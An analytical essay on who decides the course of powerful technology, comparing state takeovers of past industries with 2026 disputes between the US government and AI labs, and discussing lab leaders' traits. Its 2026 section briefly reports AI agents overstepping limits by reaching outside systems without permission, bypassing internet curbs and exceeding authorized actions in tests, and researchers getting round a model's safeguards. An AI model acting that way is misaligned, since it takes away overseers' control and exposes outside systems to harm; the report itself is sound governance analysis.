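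The comparison is a little unfair to Briggs, who had neither Groves's huge budget nor his top priority for supplies. Groves probably mattered much less to whether the US built a bomb than to whether it used one in 1945. The US would almost certainly have built one eventually under another general, but Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, so a slower chief could easily have missed the war.

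Oppenheimer was an unlikely choice as director, and someone else could well have been chosen. Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025) reprints a passage from Groves's memoir in which he recalled that nobody he spoke to was enthusiastic about Oppenheimer. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was fairly easy to design and would probably have worked under another director. The plutonium bomb was far harder, and Ord thinks it needed three other experts, including Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann, to be ready in time.

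Oppenheimer's success also gave him little power over the government. In 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead anyway. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also started atomic bomb programmes, under very different leaders, but Roosevelt was unusual in how much he committed to his. Wealth doesn't fully explain this, because Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the US spent on the bomb. Leaders therefore had some choice over how much to commit, although much of the credit for Roosevelt's commitment may belong to the people who pushed his administration into it.

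Ord also blames Roosevelt for the demand that Japan surrender unconditionally, which made the war harder to end. Roosevelt had discussed the demand with his military chiefs more than two weeks before the January 1943 press conference at which he later claimed the phrase had popped into his head, so this was not a case of one person's slip changing history.

Roosevelt died in April 1945, so Truman's succession resembles the deaths in office that Jones and Olken studied. Truman had known nothing about the atomic bomb project, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman wasn't the decider* (2025), and it carried on as before. In Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein quotes Groves's description of Truman's role as "one of noninterference". Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) reports Wellerstein's stronger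 claim that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb on Japan.

President Truman could have stopped the atomic bombing. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered the military not to drop another bomb without his express permission, and it obeyed. His office mattered a great deal, but Truman himself may have mattered little before that order, because few plausible presidents would have halted a project that had cost nearly $2 billion and might end the war.

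### Companies that governments took over

By late 1917, freight cars were jamming the ports and rail yards of the eastern US. The railway companies had tried to coordinate traffic themselves and failed. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December under a 1916 law. The government ran them as one system and paid the owners a rent based on their earlier earnings. After the war, railway unions wanted the government to keep the railways, but Congress returned them to their owners in March 1920 and strengthened the agency that regulated them.

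Wilson took over radio faster, on the day the US declared war, because stations were easier to seize or shut down and a 1912 law already covered them. After the war, the Navy asked Congress for a permanent monopoly and didn't get it. But naval officers had meanwhile encouraged General Electric to create the Radio Corporation of America, which bought out the British-controlled company that dominated American long-distance radio. The Navy lost the stations, but it got American ownership, which it had wanted most.

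Both takeovers show that a state can run a private industry without buying it, and that existing laws can let the state react very quickly. They also show that owners may get their property back when the emergency ends. But getting a lab back would matter little to its leader if the government had already made the decisive choices about AI.

The East India Company is a closer match for the fear that a company might outgrow its state. It conquered Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century, and by 1857 it had well over 200,000 soldiers. Parliament took control gradually. It began to regulate the company's rule in 1773, let ministers direct its policy in India in 1784, and ended its trade in 1833. After many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, Parliament transferred the company's powers to the Crown in August 1858.

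The East India Company lost to Parliament despite its enormous army, which supports people who expect states to win. But for decades, letters between London and India took months, and company officials started wars and annexed territory before anyone at home could object. When the Crown took over, it kept most of the conquests. The argument about short decision windows would predict a similar outcome for AI, with the state replacing the people in charge without undoing their decisions.

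### Knowledge that governments couldn't lock up

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the work in cryptography, the science of secret codes. In 1976 and 1977, American academics published ways for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Mathematicians working for British intelligence had found the same methods a few years earlier, but keeping them secret only delayed their spread.

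In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and it soon spread abroad. US export law treated such software as a weapon, and prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while the government held copies of the keys. Technology companies and civil liberties groups opposed it, a researcher found a way to bypass the government's access, and hardly anyone bought it.

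Export limits on strong cryptography lasted longer but hurt American companies, whose foreign customers could buy stronger products elsewhere. In January 2000 the government removed most of the limits. It could no longer forbid strong cryptography, so it looked for other ways to eavesdrop. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had been secretly working to weaken encryption products and standards.

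Scientists set the first restrictions on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards that matched the danger, and to put off the most hazardous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into rules for its grant holders in 1976. Congress considered binding laws but passed none, and the agency loosened its rules as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

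Asilomar is the best precedent for the industry-wide pause on AI that Lifland and colleagues want. It worked in a small field with one dominant funder and very little commercial money at the time, whereas AI labs compete for investors and customers.

### When do states prevail?

States usually gain control of a technology when it is scarce, physical and militarily decisive. The atomic bomb required rare ore and enormous plants, and by the end of the Second World War, Britain and the US controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. States gain control less often when a technology is easy to copy, as the encryption software PGP was.

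AI belongs in both groups because training a frontier model takes scarce chips and huge data centres, but the finished model is a file that people can copy. A state therefore has a much better chance of controlling a model before it is released or stolen than afterwards.

War could instead explain much of the pattern. The US took full control of the bomb, the railways and radio during world wars, but failed to control cryptography in peacetime, soon after the Cold War. If war is the cause, AI labs may stay largely independent until officials see competition with China as close to war.

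In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the US and found a recurring pattern in which the state first relies on companies and researchers, then tries to stop them from spreading the technology to its rivals. She predicted that governments would become more willing and able to control AI, including through export controls, and that researchers would lose influence. The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 fit this forecast well. But government control could grow without becoming strong enough to decide how advanced AI turns out.

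Leung also names differences that weaken any comparison with the bomb. Private investors now pay for much of the leading research. The entire US bomb programme cost about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, whereas Anthropic alone has purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion. A government that took over a lab would have to deal with the lab's investors and either keep raising such sums or provide the money itself. Unlike the bomb, which had one customer, the labs' products are sold all over the world, so controls would disrupt other businesses and anger allies.

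AI may also develop faster than the bomb did. The bomb took six and a half years from the discovery of fission, and the US government could do very little for half of that time and still take control. If the window for decisions about AI lasted only one year, the same hesitation would leave every important choice to the labs. However, governments in 2026 already know about AI and can learn from the example of the bomb.

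The six cases in the table can't settle the matter, especially since people tend to remember the technologies that states fought over. Electric light and the personal computer also changed the world, but they seldom appear in such lists because governments made no dramatic attempt to seize them. People can also easily call a technology "strategic" only after a state has taken an interest in it, which makes it almost certain that states will seem to control strategic technologies. Six cases also can't cover every combination of scarcity, physical form and military value, since there are eight even if each is simply present or absent.

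## Who made the main decisions about frontier AI in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models three days after their release, acting almost as quickly as it had when it took over radio in 1917. Officials tried several other ways of controlling who could use frontier AI that year. In the same months, the labs withheld models and paused training on their own initiative.

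### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The year's longest dispute was over how the armed forces could use Claude, an Anthropic model they were already using. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons, and the company's negotiations with the Pentagon broke down. In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still refused to allow those uses.

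OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, though Altman said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. With another supplier available, the Pentagon had less reason to compromise with Anthropic.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different rules, so the company went to court in both California and Washington, and the courts disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real grounds to think the company would sabotage its model, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. On 25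 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to keep it from doing certain tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would one day block a task the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

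The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It doesn't stop the rest of the federal government from using them. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for its restrictions, but the company kept them. If the majority's reasoning survives further review, a lab could lose military business over any firm refusal it trains into a model, though it would still choose what its models refuse.

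The courts were also slow. The appeals court ruled seven months after the designation, long after the Pentagon had begun removing Claude.

### Who could use Mythos?

In early April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, though no law required it to. It gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and gave access to more than 40 other organizations.

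Deciding who could use the model was easier than enforcing the decision. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group in a private online forum gained access without permission on the day of the announcement.

By the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, on top of the first 50 or so, but White House officials told the company they opposed the plan. They worried about misuse, and also that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing down the government's own work, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The NSA was already using the model. In the same week, the White House was drafting a way for agencies to get around the Pentagon's designation, while another part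 of the government was removing Anthropic's models.

About five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced a larger expansion than the one officials had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the expansion would add about 150 organizations, each of which had to meet security requirements, and that the company had first spent several weeks working with the US government and others. The officials may have obtained the terms they wanted, or may have dropped an objection they couldn't enforce. Their objection alone had influenced the timing of a release, but Mythos then went to about 200 organizations instead of 120.

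### The executive order and the phone call

The White House invited the leaders of five companies to the Oval Office on 21 May for the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary reviews would become a licensing system, slow American labs down and let China take the lead. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

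Under the draft, labs could choose whether to show the government a model up to 90 days before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others in the administration reportedly wanted Trump to sign it. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had asked for a much stricter policy that would require testing of advanced models.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It cut the 90 days to 30, after some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

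- The director of the NSA decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models".
- A lab may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
- The lab and the government choose those partners together.

The order adds that nothing in this process authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Trump's authority over his own agencies let him offer the labs a procedure but not make them follow it. The labs' allies also influenced the result. A single call delayed the order by 12 days, although nobody outside the White House can say whether it also led to the shorter period of access.

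After the cancelled ceremony, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that a government without settled rules would improvise under pressure and overreach. The restrictions on Fable 5 came ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

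The department had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that they don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed this one, and no other department reviewed it first.

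The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. How serious the flaw was remains in dispute. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and objected that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

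Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment of the risks, but outsiders would need to see that assessment to judge whether Lutnick overreacted.

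The legal basis was also new. The letter cited a section on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority plausible but doubted that it covered everything the letter demanded. When customers use a model over the internet, its weights never leave the company's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

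An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog makes a related objection. The government might have treated dangerous answers from the models as controlled technology, but the letter targeted the models themselves and identified no such answers. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode left these arguments untested.

On 26 June, the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of flagging more harmless requests. It also promised the government several things:

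- earlier access to important future models and their safeguards
- quick warnings when someone finds a serious way around the safeguards
- computing power for government tests, and dedicated staff for joint research

Fortune's reporter called the result a "fragile truce" (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The restriction lasted about 18 days, but its effects may last longer. When asked how the government could get the next lab to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

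The shutdown was so complete partly because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A lab that could tell them apart might have kept most of its American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that businesses work out which of their users are foreign nationals. As labs and their customers get better at this, the same kind of letter will cut off less access.

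### How voluntary was the delay of GPT-5.6?

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a lab to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model was about as capable as Mythos. The day before the news broke, Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

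Altman agreed to the limits, but told his staff that OpenAI had made clear it didn't want to release models this way in the long term. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that from 26 June, customers needed government clearance to use GPT-5.6. OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and received feedback on it. Its executives said they couldn't share how the White House made its choices, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

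Commerce Department experts then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer their questions. A source said on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

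SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports that Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, argued that the voluntary tests had become compulsory in practice and that nobody knew what a lab had to do to pass them. The White House official was right about the June order, which creates no licensing system. But Altman had just seen the government shut down a rival's best model with a letter, and any lab leader would take the next request seriously.

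Fear of the same treatment can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had started working with officials on the release before the Fable order. The government also didn't hold the model back for long. The broad release came a couple of weeks after the limited one, as Altman had told his staff he hoped it would.

### Pauses that the labs chose

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work after finding that their AI agents had reached outside systems without permission. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

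In September, after another incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and halted any work in which they used tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Soon afterwards, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

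These decisions affected the labs' work much more deeply than anything the government did in June. The labs needed no legal authority beyond control of their own computers, and they also decided when it was safe to start again.

The labs may still have had the government in mind. By August, their leaders knew how quickly Washington could restrict a model, and pausing voluntarily might have seemed better than waiting for a letter from the government. A lab that withholds a model from the public can also still use it for its own research.

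### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the government can't enforce them.

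The Accord could still matter, because auditors might look at training and internal use, which the June measures barely covered. That depends on who chooses the auditors, what they are allowed to see and whether they can publish unfavorable findings. If lab leaders can replace auditors whose findings they dislike, the Accord does little to limit their power.

Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Force would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump,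 so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would let the government respond sooner, and Clayton seems to favour it. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". He also said that when Anthropic's agents were found to have submitted incomplete visa applications during tests, officials immediately told the company to help the affected bodies repair their systems.

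So far, though, the Force can only make recommendations. At its first meeting, it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. It left a study of the risks to the president's science council. Sacks, whose call delayed the June order, leads that council and will therefore help decide which dangers the government takes seriously.

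In early November, the Justice Department added its own task force, which is meant to protect American AI from being compromised or misused by foreign actors and fraudsters and so has little to do with what a lab trains. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* treats that week's midterm elections as the bigger change, and reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress. Novak expects them to begin investigations in January that could make closeness to Trump a liability for technology companies. Congress could also give the Force's recommendations legal weight. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has already objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

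The public ownership stakes that interest Trump would not necessarily give officials more control either. When the government took a stake in Intel in 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Ordinary shares in Anthropic would bring even less influence, since the founders and the trust hold the votes that elect the directors. A stake on such terms would mainly give the public a share of the profits.

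### Laws that bind the labs

Some governments did have binding rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. This power over releases is clearer than any the US government used in June, but it doesn't let the Commission stop a training run in California. In July, the EU postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

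California's law on frontier models has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so the law covers some of the work that the federal government hardly examined. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company as large as Anthropic. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

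These laws give officials information they might not otherwise get, but a lab can still train almost any model as long as it describes its precautions truthfully.

### Stopping a release and directing a lab

In June, the US government showed that it can stop a release within days. It got Fable 5 off the market within hours of sending a letter, and it limited GPT-5.6 before launch without sending one. The timing model puts the state's weight in release decisions at roughly 0.99, assuming a reaction delay of three days and decisions spread evenly across a one-year window.

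However, both models were on general sale within three weeks. It is much less certain that the government could have kept them off the market for six months. The labs would have had more reason to go to court, where the government's novel use of export law might have failed. Officials also had reasons to settle quickly. Rozenshtein thinks a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

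The labs made nearly all the decisions about training and internal use. None of the US government's interventions that year stopped or redirected a frontier training run. The Fable letter came closest, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models. Rozenshtein points out that this could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. But the letter gave officials no say over what Anthropic trained next.

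Officials spent June arguing over access to Fable 5, whereas the acceleration that METR later measured came from models that stayed inside the lab. Anthropic had promised to let officials test important new models early, but that promise gave them no veto over how the models were used.

A government that controls releases could still use that power to control training. Labs need revenue to pay for chips, so a lab leader who expected a ban of many months might agree to stop a training run in exchange for permission to sell. An 18-day ban creates much less pressure, especially on a company that can still sell its other models.

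The government may be able to direct training even though it didn't in 2026. Officials made no serious attempt, which is better evidence of what they wanted than of what they could do. Still, a government that had never practised would need time to learn how. Judging by 2026, lab leaders are more likely to make the decisive choices if those come soon and inside the labs, while the state is more likely to make them if they are about who may use a finished model.

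The table gives the main American decisions in rough order of time.

| Decision | Who decided | Authority | Speed | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting of Anthropic | Trump and Hegseth | Supply-chain rules | Took effect months before the main court rulings | One court upheld it and another rejected a parallel designation; Anthropic kept its restrictions |
| Limited release of Mythos | Anthropic | Control of its own model | Before any general release | Mostly, but a few outsiders got in |
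| Wider access to Mythos | Anthropic, after White House objections | Persuasion on the government's side | About five weeks from objection to expansion | A larger expansion went ahead |
| Voluntary access before release | Trump | Authority over federal agencies | 12 days after the cancelled signing | Yes, but labs may decline |
| Restriction of Fable 5 | Lutnick | Export-control law | Three days after release | For about 18 days |
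| Delay of GPT-5.6 | White House offices, with OpenAI's agreement | A request | Before launch | For 13 days |
| Training pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic | Control of their own systems | During the summer and again in September | The labs decided when to resume |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Release authority | Before the planned October launch | OpenAI dropped its October plan |
| White House Accord | Trump and six companies | Voluntary promises | Signed on 29 September | Nobody can enforce it |
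| Super Intelligence Force | Trump | Authority over federal agencies | Five days after the Accord | It can only recommend, with a report due around February 2027 |

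## Which traits of lab leaders matter, and how much do they change what labs do?

Other people in the lab leaders' jobs may or may not have made different decisions in 2026. People who say that a lab leader's character matters could mean any of at least six traits, each of which would affect different decisions.

| Trait | Meaning | A decision it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Final values | What kind of future the leader ultimately wants | Whose interests a superintelligent model serves after its lab has beaten every rival |
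| Willingness to give up power | Readiness to lose influence, money or a lead for the common good | Whether to delay a model when a rival is about to launch |
| Honesty | Telling directors, officials and staff the truth when it is awkward | Whether to tell the board about a failed safety test |
| Tolerance of risk | How large a chance of disaster the leader will accept for a given gain | Whether to keep using a model that may be working against the lab |
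| Openness to correction | Readiness to change course when evidence or critics expose a mistake | Whether to abandon a training method after an agent escapes |
| Dark traits | Psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism | Whether to punish an employee who reports a danger |

These traits don't always go together. An honest leader can be reckless and say so. A leader with admirable aims might hide a failed test because the news would help a worse rival.

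### Values or restraint?

Siméon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI and posts online as simeon_c, thinks people who judge lab leaders pay too much attention to final values, which matter mainly if a leader has won the race and has no competitors left. Until then, a leader can almost always gain power by cutting back on safety or sharing less with others. Two leaders who want the same future will act very differently if one takes these opportunities and the other doesn't.

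Campos therefore gives little weight to safety work that doesn't require a leader to give up power, such as research that also improves the product. Even leaders who grab power will support that work. He would look at what a leader does when safety and power conflict.

The public record partly supports him. In 2015, according to TIME, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three kept building more powerful models, so their stated concern does little to distinguish them.

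The main problem with Campos's argument is that restraint itself depends on what a leader values and believes. Suppose a leader can launch a model now or test it for longer. Launching now carries a 12% risk of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, a 60% chance that the leader's lab wins the race. Waiting lowers these figures to 5% and 40%. The leader rates a future in which the lab wins at 100, a future in which a rival wins at 60, and a catastrophe at 0. The expected values are

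Launch: 0.88 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60) = 73.9

Wait: 0.95 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60) = 72.2

This leader launches. If the same leader rated a rival's victory at 80 instead of 60, launching would be worth 81.0 and waiting 83.6, so the leader would wait. The leader wants the same future in both cases and changes only their estimate of how bad a rival's victory would be. So a leader who distrusts rivals enough will race because they care about humanity.

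Amodei described a similar dilemma to an audience in 2025, saying that building too fast risks losing control of AI, while building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has accused him of thinking that only he can build AI safely. Amodei called that accusation an "outrageous lie".

Final values may also matter earlier than Campos suggests, because labs train values into their models long before anyone has won the race. He does accept that judgment matters alongside restraint, including how well a leader responds to evidence and resists wishful thinking. In the example, good judgment would help the leader decide whether the right figure is 60 or 80. Restraint is also a more practical test of a leader, because outsiders can watch for it during the race, whereas they may learn a leader's final values only when it is too late to do anything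 about them.

### Dark traits and the road to power

Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own ends, and narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and crave admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness and callousness with a lack of guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's suffering. All four traits come in degrees, and someone who scores high on one tends to score high on the others.

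Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that a leader with strong dark traits would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions while developing powerful AI, and would probably be quicker to threaten rivals. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, but admit that historians may notice dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. They also say the evidence is fairly weak that such leaders worsen broader dangers, such as war.

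Strong dark traits are uncommon but not rare. According to *What is malevolence?*, a later review of how such traits are measured and how common they are, psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2% of the population. About 3% of the people who took one online test of dark traits gave answers that the reviewers would find worrying in someone with significant influence over advanced AI. In a study of more than 37,000 people, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering themselves. However, people who choose to take such a test may not be typical, and agreeing with a statement is very different from acting on it.

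Althaus and Baumann suggest that people with dark traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because narcissists and Machiavellians want power and may be good at getting it. The effect looks small in ordinary organizations, at least for psychopathy. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined many earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.07 between psychopathy and becoming a leader.

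Even a weak correlation between psychopathy and the ability to rise to power matters somewhat at the very top. Suppose 2% of the population is above some worrying level of psychopathy, and a group of leaders is drawn from the one in a thousand people who are best at rising to power. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.07 would put about 3.4% of those leaders above that level. The figure could be higher for founders, who skipped the usual selection. It could be lower because the impulsiveness that often comes with psychopathy makes it harder to keep power.

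### Why outsiders can't diagnose a lab leader

In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, then running for president, was psychologically fit for the job. 1,189 of those who replied said he was not, although they had never examined him. Goldwater won a libel suit against the magazine, and the American Psychiatric Association has told its members since 1973 not to diagnose public figures they haven't examined.

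The difficulty is worse for dark traits. Althaus and Baumann point out that callous people with good self-control have no reason to see a therapist and seldom end up in court, so researchers mostly study the ones who got caught. Interviews and questionnaires are easy to cheat. Former colleagues would know more, but those who speak publicly about lab leaders often run rival companies or are testifying in a lawsuit.

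Sincere moral convictions don't rule out dark traits in a leader. *What is malevolence?* says Stalin probably had strong dark traits, yet he repeatedly risked prison and his life for communism. A narcissist may sincerely believe that nobody else can save the world.

Dangerous traits are also hard to identify reliably because they are rare. Suppose 3% of lab leaders had such traits, and an observer correctly classified 80% of the leaders with them and 80% of those without. Only about 11% of the leaders the observer called dangerous would really be dangerous, because harmless leaders would outnumber dangerous ones by more than thirty to one. It is safer to judge leaders by what they did when honesty or restraint was against their interests.

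### Different choices under similar pressure

Some lab leaders have faced similar choices and decided differently. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic kept its restrictions and OpenAI signed a contract. The comparison isn't perfect, since OpenAI said its contract had limits too, and OpenAI stood to gain a customer that Anthropic had just lost.

Founders also differ in how much power they keep for themselves. In the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman testified that the co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to the company if he controlled it and then died. Musk reportedly said he might pass it to his children. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman called this a "hair-raising moment". Altman also said that Musk wanted total control at first and promised to reduce it later, which Altman didn't believe.

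Musk was suing the man who gave that account, but Musk's later control of SpaceX fits it. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, share votes among themselves and let a trust elect most of the directors. Both companies needed enormous sums from investors and competed for the same researchers, so competition can't have dictated either arrangement. Altman's record is less clear. He testified that he and the other founders had believed no one person should be in charge of AGI, but he now has more discretion at OpenAI than its formal structure suggests.

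The two largest independent labs also disagreed about selling shares to the public. In September 2026, Altman said that a listing that year would be "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety, and Anthropic went ahead with its own in November. Altman may have given up little by not listing that year, because OpenAI's finance chief had told employees in August that a listing could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

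Leaders' views may differ widely between labs but little among the people who might plausibly lead any one lab. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly because they wanted to build AI with more attention to safety, and they hired people who agreed with them. If Amodei resigned, his successor would probably be a co-founder with similar views. If leaders' views do follow this pattern, who founded a lab matters more than who currently runs it.

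### When competition won

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

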